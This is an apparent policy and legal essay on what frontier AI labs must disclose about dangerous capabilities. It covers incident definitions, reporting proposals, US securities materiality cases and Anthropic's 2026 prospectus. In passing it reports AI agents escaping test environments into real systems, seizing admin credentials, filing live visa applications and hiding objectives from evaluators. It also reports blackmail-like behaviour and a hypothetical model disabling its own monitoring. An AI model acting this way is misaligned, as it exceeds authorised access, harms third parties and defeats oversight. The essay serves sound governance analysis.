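# What AI Labs Should Have to Disclose About New Capabilities, and to Whom

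## What there is to disclose, and to whom

AI labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI test their models before selling them, and often use them in their own research first. A lab is therefore usually the first to learn that a model can break into computer networks or give real help to someone making a pathogen, and for a while it may be the only one to know. Disclosure rules determine what the lab must then tell outsiders, which outsiders it must tell, and how soon. Drug makers, airlines and listed companies have worked under similar rules for decades, but the rules for advanced AI are new and patchy. California and the European Union already have some, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report even that its AI has escaped its controls.

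### Terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current capability, as Claude Mythos Preview was when Anthropic announced it in 2026. Lawmakers tend to define the frontier with a number, usually the computing power used in training. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues noted in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). Such a threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated as training methods improve. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a model that took 10²⁶ operations one year could be matched the next with about 3 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. *Frontier AI Safety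 and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed figure, so the boundary moves as the technology does. That definition is closer to what people worry about, but it is hard to apply before a model is trained, because nobody can measure its abilities yet.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body that includes the largest US labs, gives as examples work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive hacking, and a model's ability to act on its own. Many of these abilities also have good uses, so the field calls them "dual-use". For example, a model that finds an unknown flaw in a web browser helps the people who patch browsers as much as the people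 who attack them.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that obliges the developer to act when a model reaches it. Labs wrote the early ones for themselves. *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), a survey by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, records Anthropic's pledge to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, the second of its safety levels. Google DeepMind calls its version a "Critical Capability Level". If a model reaches one, and the company judges that it poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share information with the authorities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that passage half marks, because words like "may" and "aim to" commit the company to little. The word "unmitigated" weakens the commitment just as much, because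 a lab that thinks its own safeguards are good enough can cross the threshold without telling anyone.

Internal deployment means the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Some researchers use the term only for models that outsiders cannot use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out a lot. For example, OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. The narrow definition would exclude this use because customers also had access to Codex, even though the tool was working on the lab's most sensitive systems. Charnock and colleagues instead count a model as internally deployed if it does work that materially shapes the lab's research, development or infrastructure.

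A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023. Because the card normally comes out when the model is released, a model that a lab keeps for its own staff may never get one.

### What a lab might report

The clearest case is a capability found in testing, as when an evaluator asks a model to find a flaw in a piece of software and write a working attack, and it does. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) proposes that labs share even "precursory" capabilities, the early signs that a dangerous one is coming, when they first identify them and before they deploy the model.

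Reporting an unexpected jump in ability is different, because what matters is the size of the change. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report scores on public tests of AI research and software engineering, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, at every major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Labs would also describe in broad terms where their internal models are ahead of their public ones, for instance in hacking. Charnock and colleagues concede that the best models may already score close to the maximum on these tests, in which case the tests could not register the next jump.

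Before a training run, there is no model to test, so the lab can report only its plans. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier run. Over time, companies could also have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do, and perhaps get approval. Barnett gives the best reason to require notice this early. Training leaves many copies of a model spread across many chips, and no one can prove to others that a developer has deleted them all, so a dangerous model is easiest to stop before it is trained.

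Incidents are another thing to disclose. The US government defines a control incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from its agencies for standards, signals intelligence and cyber defence (NIST, NSA and CISA). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) A control incident happens when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside is affected. If an attacker tricked the agent into it, the agencies class the event differently. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an event that fits the definition. An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the live State Department site and filed 20 incomplete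 visa applications there.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The three agencies define their version as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Definitions vary, which affects how much a law covers. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts anything that "did or could have caused harm" as an incident, which includes near misses. People also disagree about whether reporting near misses should be mandatory. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad legal triggers bury serious reports under trivial ones and discourage companies from raising early warnings. GovAI, a research centre, published the policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026, after AI agents had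 broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. It recommends making near-miss reports compulsory and covering events during training, testing and internal use. The Forum's worry about trivial reports is reasonable, but its members are the companies that would have to file.

A lab's use of AI in its own research is ongoing, so no single event prompts a report. Charnock and colleagues want to know which tasks the models do, whether they run for seconds or days without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. One reason is that a model with bad aims, or one that an intruder has compromised, could skew safety research or poison its successor's training data. The other is that the figures show how fast a lab is speeding up. Anthropic, for example, reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average.

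The last item is a change in the lab's own risk assessment of a model that has not itself changed, often because a safeguard has turned out weaker than the lab thought. Charnock and colleagues mention a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Such a finding can lower a lab's confidence in a model that passed its tests months earlier.

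Outsiders may discover an incident on their own, since the owner of a hacked server has a fair chance of noticing. But test results, jumps on internal benchmarks and revised assessments exist only in the lab's files.

### Possible recipients

A regulator with legal powers can demand more tests, set conditions or fine a lab that hid something. Security agencies can judge whether a new ability changes the threat from hackers or biological weapons. Government testing institutes can check a lab's claims themselves. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, access to non-public versions of the filters that guard their models. The testers found ways around the filters and used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

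It is harder to decide what to disclose to allied governments. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) sorts what national institutes hold into material to share by default, material to judge case by case, and material to share only between partners with strong mutual trust. Caution is needed because careless sharing could leak capabilities or damage the institutes' relations with the labs that supply the information.

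Other developers can test their own models for the same ability and fix the same weakness, but they are also competitors. Charnock and colleagues point out that public news of a lab moving much of its computing power to internal research could push its rivals to do the same. Independent experts pose less of that risk and can check a lab's reasoning, as METR did when it questioned Anthropic about the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anyone whose systems an AI agent has entered needs to be told quickly, with enough technical detail to close the hole. The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance lists coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public as three separate practices.

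Investors can reprice a company's shares or sue its directors. The public can do less with technical detail, but a published statement lets anyone check the lab's later statements against it. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public high-level summaries and sharing sensitive details confidentially with regulators and trusted third parties.

### A first full proposal

Kolt and colleagues combined these pieces into one proposal in 2024. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind and others at universities and policy institutes, so the proposal reflects what at least some people inside a lab thought workable. They want reporting to make the people concerned aware of the risks, push developers towards better safety practices, and give policymakers enough information to regulate well.

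Kolt and colleagues then sort information by who should get it. Details of development and deployment, such as a model's architecture, training data, computing power and upcoming training runs, go to government alone. Information about a lab's safety measures and about risks and harms, including dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses, goes to government, other participating developers and independent experts. They admit that the two kinds overlap. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions is a safety measure that also helps the model perform well.

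Before a government body receives any of this, it should have the information security to prevent leaks, the technical competence to understand what it reads, the staff and legal authority to act on a report, and the independence to act impartially. Kolt and colleagues doubt that any one agency will suit every kind of report, and suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might take the reports in their own fields.

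Developers would receive information only if they contributed their own, which gives a lab a reason to join and stops others from free-riding. A similar arrangement now exists among members of the Frontier Model Forum, who agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Forum has piloted the exchange among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The exchange does not yet include government, which Kolt and colleagues put at the centre, but the Forum says it is exploring that.

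Oddly, the sorting protects trade secrets more tightly than dangerous knowledge. In the paper's biosecurity example, a list of the biology papers in the training data goes only to government, while results showing that a model can help make a pandemic pathogen also go to competitors and outside experts. Kolt and colleagues recognize the hazard. They require the experts to have strong information security, and they suggest that labs might tell only some government bodies about dual-use abilities. Their list of recipients doesn't include investors or the general public.

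They acknowledge that a legal duty to hand over test results may lead some labs to test less thoroughly. Reports can also expose a company to lawsuits. Hoefer makes this point about incident reports in particular, because a plaintiff can learn from a candid one what the company knew and when. Their remedies include legal safe harbours for companies that report, anonymising the reports that go to other developers (but not those that go to government), and penalties for false reports. They leave the timing open. A duty could start on a date, such as a set number of days before release, or when a model reaches a capability threshold, which is harder to define.

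Disclosure rules have to deal with three conflicting interests. Public oversight favours early and detailed reports, because officials and citizens cannot respond to a danger they don't know about. Investor protection favours telling the whole market at once, so that nobody trades on facts that others lack. Limiting proliferation favours telling few people and giving little detail, because knowing that a dangerous capability exists, or how a lab produced it, may help others acquire it.

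### The gap in US federal law

An AI incident can trigger several general disclosure rules that already apply to American companies. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), describes them. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, and federal statutes add duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products.

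Each of these applies only after something has gone wrong for a particular kind of person. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a lab may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or sector-specific rule. Much of what a lab might report can fall outside all four, including a capability found in testing, a sudden jump, a planned training run, a near miss, a model's work on its successor and a revised risk assessment. State laws cover some of this, though Fischer and Presta call the laws' definition of a reportable incident narrow.

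A House bill introduced in June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). In September, two Democratic and two Republican senators announced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies, as Gold reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). The White House has told developers to disclose incidents immediately. But at the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report. Among existing federal rules, the four-day rule for public companies has the firmest deadline, but the four days start only once the company has decided that the incident matters to its investors.

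## Materiality in US securities law

The four-day rule for public companies covers only material incidents, and most other disclosure duties in US securities law are also limited to material information. Roughly, a fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Four Supreme Court cases largely define that standard. None of them involves AI. Two arose from mergers, one from a cold remedy and one from fuel oil storage. Under them, an AI lab has to tell investors less about a dangerous capability than one might expect.

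### The reasonable shareholder

The definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC from its founder's family and put five of its own nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The board then approved a sale of TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending it. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the statement omitted that National's president chaired TSC's board and that both companies had told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that National "may be deemed" TSC's parent.

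Federal rules forbid omitting a material fact from such a statement if the omission makes it misleading. The court of appeals had defined "material" to include every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this too broad, since managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important to the vote. Northway did not have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote.

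Later cases quote the Court's second version of the test, under which the missing fact must have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" that investors had. TSC's shareholders already knew about the 34% stake and the five directors, so they could see that National had influence over the company. The Court would not say that the missing job titles were so obviously important that reasonable people could not disagree, and it sent the case back.

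Materiality depends on the total mix of information available to investors, so the same capability can be material one year and immaterial the next. If nobody outside the labs has seen a model that can break into networks on its own, news of one changes that mix significantly. Once several labs sell such models, another lab's discovery that its model can do the same adds little for investors, even though network owners face more danger than before. The Court also left most of these judgements to juries, so a lab's lawyers have to guess what a jury will find important.

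### Small chances of large losses

A dangerous capability may cost a lab a great deal or nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with uncertain events of this kind in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Combustion Engineering began merger talks with Basic in September 1976. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating before its board accepted Combustion's offer in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. In connection with buying or selling securities, it forbids untrue statements of material facts and omissions of material facts that make a statement misleading.

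Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on price and structure. One reason offered was that many deals collapse, so early news would mislead people. The Court answered with a lower court's remark that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". Another reason was that negotiations need secrecy. The Court replied that secrecy might affect whether a company has a duty to speak, but not whether a fact is important to investors. It granted that a clear rule would be easier to follow, but thought that any single event used as the test would treat too many or too few facts as material.

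The same reasoning about secrecy applies to AI. A lab may have good reasons for not telling the public that its model can design a pathogen, but those reasons do not make the fact immaterial. The lab can rely on them only if it has no duty to disclose.

For uncertain events, the Supreme Court adopted a test from a 1968 appeals court decision about a mining company that found ore and kept the discovery quiet. The test weighs the probability that an event will happen against how large it would be for the company as a whole. To judge the probability of a merger, a court can look at board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and talks between the principals. Similar evidence at an AI lab might be board minutes about delaying a launch, or an instruction to the sales team to stop signing customers. The Court did not address earnings forecasts or other speculative information, but lower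 courts have since applied the test well beyond mergers.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A listed lab is worth $200 billion. In testing, its staff find that its main model gives real help to someone making a pathogen. They think their safeguards will hold, but see a 5% chance that the lab will have to withdraw the model, which would wipe out $60 billion of the company's value. The expected loss is:

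0.05 × $60 billion = $3 billion, or 1.5% of the company's value

The Court set no cut-off, and cited an SEC advisory committee's view that nobody can turn materiality into a numerical formula, so the 1.5% does not settle the matter. But most investors would want to know about a one-in-twenty chance of losing 30% of their money, and I expect a jury would agree. With a 0.1% chance of withdrawal, the expected loss drops to $60 million, or 0.03% of the company, which is too small to notice among ordinary daily price movements. With a 40% chance, it is $24 billion, and the lab would struggle to argue that the fact was unimportant.

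The same finding is less likely to be material at a bigger company. If the model belongs to a conglomerate worth $3 trillion, the expected loss is still $3 billion, but that is only 0.1% of the company's value, and the conglomerate could reasonably treat it as immaterial. This affects labs differently because Google DeepMind is a small part of Alphabet, while other labs sell little except AI.

The result also depends on how cautious the lab is. The $60 billion is the cost of withdrawing the model, so a lab that would keep selling it regardless is less likely to lose that money and has less to tell its investors. Lawsuits and regulators would reduce this difference between cautious and less cautious labs, but probably not eliminate it. A dangerous capability can also be good news for shareholders. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is a valuable product, and investors may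 first hear about that ability as a selling point.

### Harm to people who own no shares

These sums include the losses of people the pathogen would make ill only to the extent that those losses would cost the company money, through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or a ban.

If there is a 1% chance that someone uses the same invented lab's model to do $500 billion of damage, the expected harm to the world is $5 billion. If courts and regulators could make the lab pay $10 billion, the expected cost to its shareholders is $100 million, or 0.05% of the company's value. Even if the law made the lab pay for all the damage, shareholders could lose at most the $200 billion their shares are worth, which makes their expected loss $2 billion. The other $300 billion of damage, and any damage beyond that, would not affect the materiality calculation.

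The formula in *Basic* measures an event against the activity of the company that has to disclose it. Pension funds and index funds own a slice of nearly every listed company, so they would pay for the damage through their other holdings, but the formula doesn't count those losses.

The SEC has been moving further from requiring disclosure for the benefit of people other than investors. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind its rules requiring climate-related information in annual reports and registration statements, with materiality "as the North Star". Green Building Law Update's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) lists the SEC's reasons, including that the rules go well beyond the concerns of the securities laws and cost companies more than the information is worth. The comment period ran until August 3. The proposal would not change the definition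 of materiality, but a special SEC rule on dangerous AI capabilities would face the same objections.

### A few reports of lost smell

The invented lab knew its odds, but a real one is more likely to have a few worrying results and no agreement about what they mean. Of the four cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) is closest to that situation. Matrixx made Zicam, a cold remedy containing zinc that people sprayed or squeezed into their noses. The investors who sued said Zicam brought in about 70% of the company's sales.

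In 1999 a neurologist phoned Matrixx's customer service line about a cluster of patients who had lost their sense of smell after using the company's zinc nasal gel. In 2002 a researcher at the University of Colorado told the company's head of research about earlier studies linking zinc to loss of smell. By September 2003 one of her colleagues had seen ten such patients, and the two planned to present the cases at a medical conference. Matrixx wrote to him that he did not have permission to use the product's name, and he removed it from his poster. By early February 2004, nine people had filed four lawsuits.

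Meanwhile Matrixx told investors to expect revenue to grow by more than 50%, and later by 80%. In its November 2003 quarterly filing, it warned that product liability claims could hurt the business but did not disclose that two people had already sued. (Readers of any list of risk factors, including the one in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, can check whether a risk described as possible has already occurred.) On January 30, 2004, a news agency reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was looking into complaints, and the shares fell from $13.55 to $11.97. In a press release, Matrixx called the claims "completely unfounded and misleading", and the price recovered to $13.40. Four days after the release, a television programme reported the Colorado findings, and the shares fell to $9.94.

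Matrixx argued that such reports cannot be material until there are enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone is unlikely to explain them. According to the Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, its lawyer pointed out that the complaint described no more than 23 reports. Justice Ginsburg replied that the investors might find many more once they could demand the company's records.

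All nine justices rejected the company's rule. Doctors also infer causes from evidence other than statistical significance, such as how soon the harm follows the dose and whether there is a plausible biological mechanism. A rare side effect may never produce enough cases for a significance test, and some of the trials needed to settle the question would be unethical. Regulators do not wait for statistical significance either. When the FDA warned Matrixx in 2009 that Zicam might pose a serious risk, it cited 130 reports of lost smell, the scarcity of such reports for similar products, and published research on zinc. The Court reasoned that if doctors and regulators act on that kind of evidence, reasonable investors may too.

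The Court also said that the mere existence of adverse event reports is not enough to make them material, because a patient who falls ill after taking a drug may have fallen ill for some other reason. The FDA logged nearly 500,000 such reports in 2009, though its reporting system did not yet cover remedies like Zicam at the time of the events in the case. Materiality requires "something more", which can come from the source, content and context of the reports. In this case, Matrixx had heard from medical researchers who pointed to a mechanism for the harm, and the product involved earned most of the company's money.

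This ruling decided only whether the lawsuit could go ahead. The Court assumed that the investors' allegations were true and did not find that Matrixx had committed fraud. The investors still had to prove that the company meant to deceive them, or was at least deliberately reckless. The Court inferred that Matrixx took the reports seriously partly because it had hired a consultant to review the product, which is awkward for anyone who wants companies to investigate problems. But the Court gave most weight to a press release implying that studies had shown Zicam did not cause smell loss, when Matrixx had done no studies of smell loss.

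Suppose a lab runs a safety test 1,000 times, and its new model tries to switch off its own monitoring in four runs, compared with two for the previous model. The difference is not statistically significant, but after *Matrixx* the lab could not call the result immaterial for that reason alone. A court would consider the source of the result, such as an outside evaluator or an automated flag that nobody has checked. It would consider the content, such as whether the transcripts show the model working out how to avoid notice or just running the wrong command. It would also consider the context, above all whether the model earns most of the lab's revenue and what the lab has told the public about its safety.

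Labs have less excuse than drug makers for not checking a finding, because they can rerun the same test thousands of times without hurting anyone. A lab that dismissed an outside finding without rerunning the test would look a lot like Matrixx. But strange transcripts are as routine in AI testing as adverse event reports are in the drug industry, and most would not be material. The four transcripts, however alarming, would probably not be material either if they came from a research prototype that earns nothing and has little bearing on the lab's future products.

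### Silence and half-truths

A company may be free to say nothing about a fact even when it is material. According to a footnote in *Basic*, "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5," and "no comment" is equivalent to silence. The company in that case faced a lawsuit because it issued denials.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company's silence about a new regulation. A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids in large terminals, including a heavy fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020, which Macquarie did not discuss in its offering documents. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil was shrinking, and its shares fell by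 about 41%.

Moab Partners, an investor, argued that Macquarie had broken the SEC's Item 303, which requires companies to report certain known threats to their revenue. An appeals court held that this breach could support a fraud suit by itself. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the SEC's antifraud rule at issue, covers half-truths, which are accurate statements that leave out something critical, but not pure omissions, where the company says nothing on the subject. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

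For an AI lab, silence about an internal model's hacking ability would normally be a pure omission. Publishing a system card is riskier. If the card reports that a model refused nearly every harmful request but leaves out that testers got round the safeguards in an afternoon, investors could argue that the lab told them a half-truth. They would still have to show that the omission was material and that the lab meant to deceive or was reckless. A lab that publishes nothing faces little risk under this rule.

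Labaton's *The Supreme Court's Macquarie Infrastructure Decision*, a commentary from a law firm that represents investors, raises the same worry about companies in general. It suggests that the ruling may encourage them to stay silent on troubling topics, leaving investors to rely on analysts who ask pointed questions. Labs cannot stay entirely silent, because their customers expect some account of safety and a few laws now require one, but they can keep that account short and vague.

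### Duties to report, for public and private companies

The duty to disclose comes from other rules. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires public companies to file regular reports, including one each year and one for most quarters. In these, Item 303 requires them to describe "known trends or uncertainties" that have had, or are "reasonably likely" to have, a material effect, good or bad, on revenue or income. The invented lab's 5% chance of withdrawing its main model may be material under *Basic*, but it is hard to call a 5% chance reasonably likely, so the lab might break no rule by saying nothing about it.

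If a company violates Item 303 by omitting a subject entirely, shareholders cannot sue over the omission under Rule 10b-5(b), but the SEC can still enforce Item 303. Companies must also file a current report on Form 8-K soon after certain listed events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, but the list does not include a new capability or a failed safety test.

The law is stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. The company must file a registration statement, and under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 investors can sue if that document omits a material fact that the rules require, even if nothing it does say is misleading. A lab therefore has the strongest legal reason to be thorough when it goes public, which may be years after it started building dangerous models.

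Private companies have much lighter disclosure duties. They generally file no annual, quarterly or current reports, though a company with enough shareholders can come under the reporting rules without listing on an exchange. Rule 10b-5 still applies, because it covers the purchase or sale of any security. A private lab may not lie or tell half-truths to a venture fund that is buying its shares, or to employees who are selling theirs. But a fund can question the lab privately and agree to keep the answers confidential, so the public may learn nothing. Two labs with equally dangerous models can therefore owe the public very different amounts of information because only one raised its money on a stock exchange.

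### The cybersecurity incident rule

In 2023 the SEC added cybersecurity incidents to the list of events that companies must report on Form 8-K, and the rule was still in force when Merken and Scarcella described it in September 2026. A company that discovers an incident must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material, but the rule sets no fixed time limit for that decision. The four-day reporting deadline starts only once the company decides that the incident is material. The report must cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company's finances and operations. The company can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response.

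A company can delay disclosure only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and tells the SEC so in writing. The delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30 days and, in extraordinary circumstances involving national security, by a final 60. After those 120 days, only the SEC can grant more time. The company usually has to persuade the Justice Department within the same four days, so the government learns of the incident before investors do.

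That arrangement would suit some dangerous capabilities, but the rule does not cover them. It defines an incident as an unauthorized event that jeopardizes the company's own information systems or the data in them, so a capability found in testing does not count. An agent disabling its lab's internal monitoring might count, if the damage were material. But if a lab's agent escaped and broke into another company's servers without endangering the lab's own, that company could have to report an incident when the lab might not.

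## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus

Before a company first sells shares to the US public, it files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, a description for investors of the company's business, accounts, managers and risks. The company cannot complete any sales until the statement takes effect. SEC staff read drafts and send comments, but they do not vouch for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

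Anthropic filed its statement on October 26, 2026. Section 11, the stricter rule for companies going public, applies to it.

### The risk factor rule

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what filings must contain, requires a "Risk Factors" section that discusses the material factors that make a company's shares "speculative or risky" and explains concisely how each one affects the company or the shares. The SEC discourages including risks that could apply to any business and wants companies that include them anyway to put them last. If the section runs past 15 pages, the company must put a summary of at most two pages near the front. The SEC added that requirement in 2020, partly to encourage shorter sections.

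Lawyers have good reasons to write long risk sections. Investors who lose money look for a risk that the company left out, and under section 11 they don't have to prove that it meant to mislead them. They can also sue the directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares, who escape liability only by showing that they took reasonable care. An unnecessary warning does the company little harm by comparison. Warnings also protect a company's optimistic statements, because courts are reluctant to call a forecast misleading if the company explained specifically why it might fail. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

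### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, or 28%. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI and went public in June 2026, used 38 of more than 250 pages for them, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

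The length alone proves little. Mills's chart also shows 50,400 words for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and poses no obvious existential risk. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business problems, such as dependence on a few large customers and the cost of computing power. SpaceX's 38 pages also cover rockets and satellites, so they do not measure how much it told investors about AI.

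Anthropic's warnings about its technology are more unusual. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that it expects future models to have them too. The company also pointed to attacks in which hackers had already used AI to find software flaws and write malware.

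Anthropic warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It attributed this risk to aims that differ from what people intended, badly specified objectives, and self-protective behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a related warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic added that an accident at another lab could also hurt its business by causing a public backlash or sweeping new rules.

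Anthropic's models also help to build their successors. They write a large and growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Like Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could undermine this work and the training of later models. It also warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Even so, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who follows the labs, concludes that having AI improve AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

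Anthropic also told investors that its models' capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures. Some models have become better at getting around safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure their alignment (how well they pursue the aims people intended). According to Mills, Anthropic also warned that models could soon do so much work on their own that human reviewers cannot keep up.

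### Warnings and facts

Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the analyst Rolfes suggested in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that investors check it for material safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring. Of these, Anthropic's disclosures were strongest on governance. On the cover alone, it explains that a trust with no financial stake will be able to elect most of the board, while the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Shareholders who dislike the safety disclosures can therefore sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders.

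Anthropic also told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also acknowledged behaviour resembling blackmail in AI models, including its own.

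The filing added little to what Anthropic had already published about the break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three of them on July 30. Anthropic had searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research test model. Two of the three victims had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. On September 9, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all four cases, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

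The sentence about weapons is more revealing, because Anthropic stated a dangerous capability as a fact in a document that exposes it to lawsuits. But it did not name the models there or say how much help they could give, so investors cannot tell how much the risk has changed since last year. The advantage of this vagueness is that it also gives would-be attackers little information.

The filing also contains little about particular unreleased models. Neither Mills nor Ortutay reports any passage about one, such as Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally. The internal research model in the July incidents is a partial exception, since Anthropic reported what the model did but not what else it could do. The closest thing to news about future models came on November 2, when Anthropic amended the filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*,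 found a new sentence in the risk factors stating that Anthropic's internal estimates and its expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That is specific enough to be useful, because meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules.

Anthropic was less direct about how likely a catastrophe is. It wrote that concerns "have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger. Anthropic's staff have been blunter elsewhere. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The website The State of AI reported that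 a few weeks before the filing, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Under the test in *Basic*, even a 10% chance of losing everything is large enough to be material. But buying another company's shares would not protect anyone from human extinction, so Amodei's estimate may not help an investor choose between companies. The estimate matters a great deal to voters and regulators, but Item 105 disclosures are meant for investors.

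### Calling a risk hypothetical

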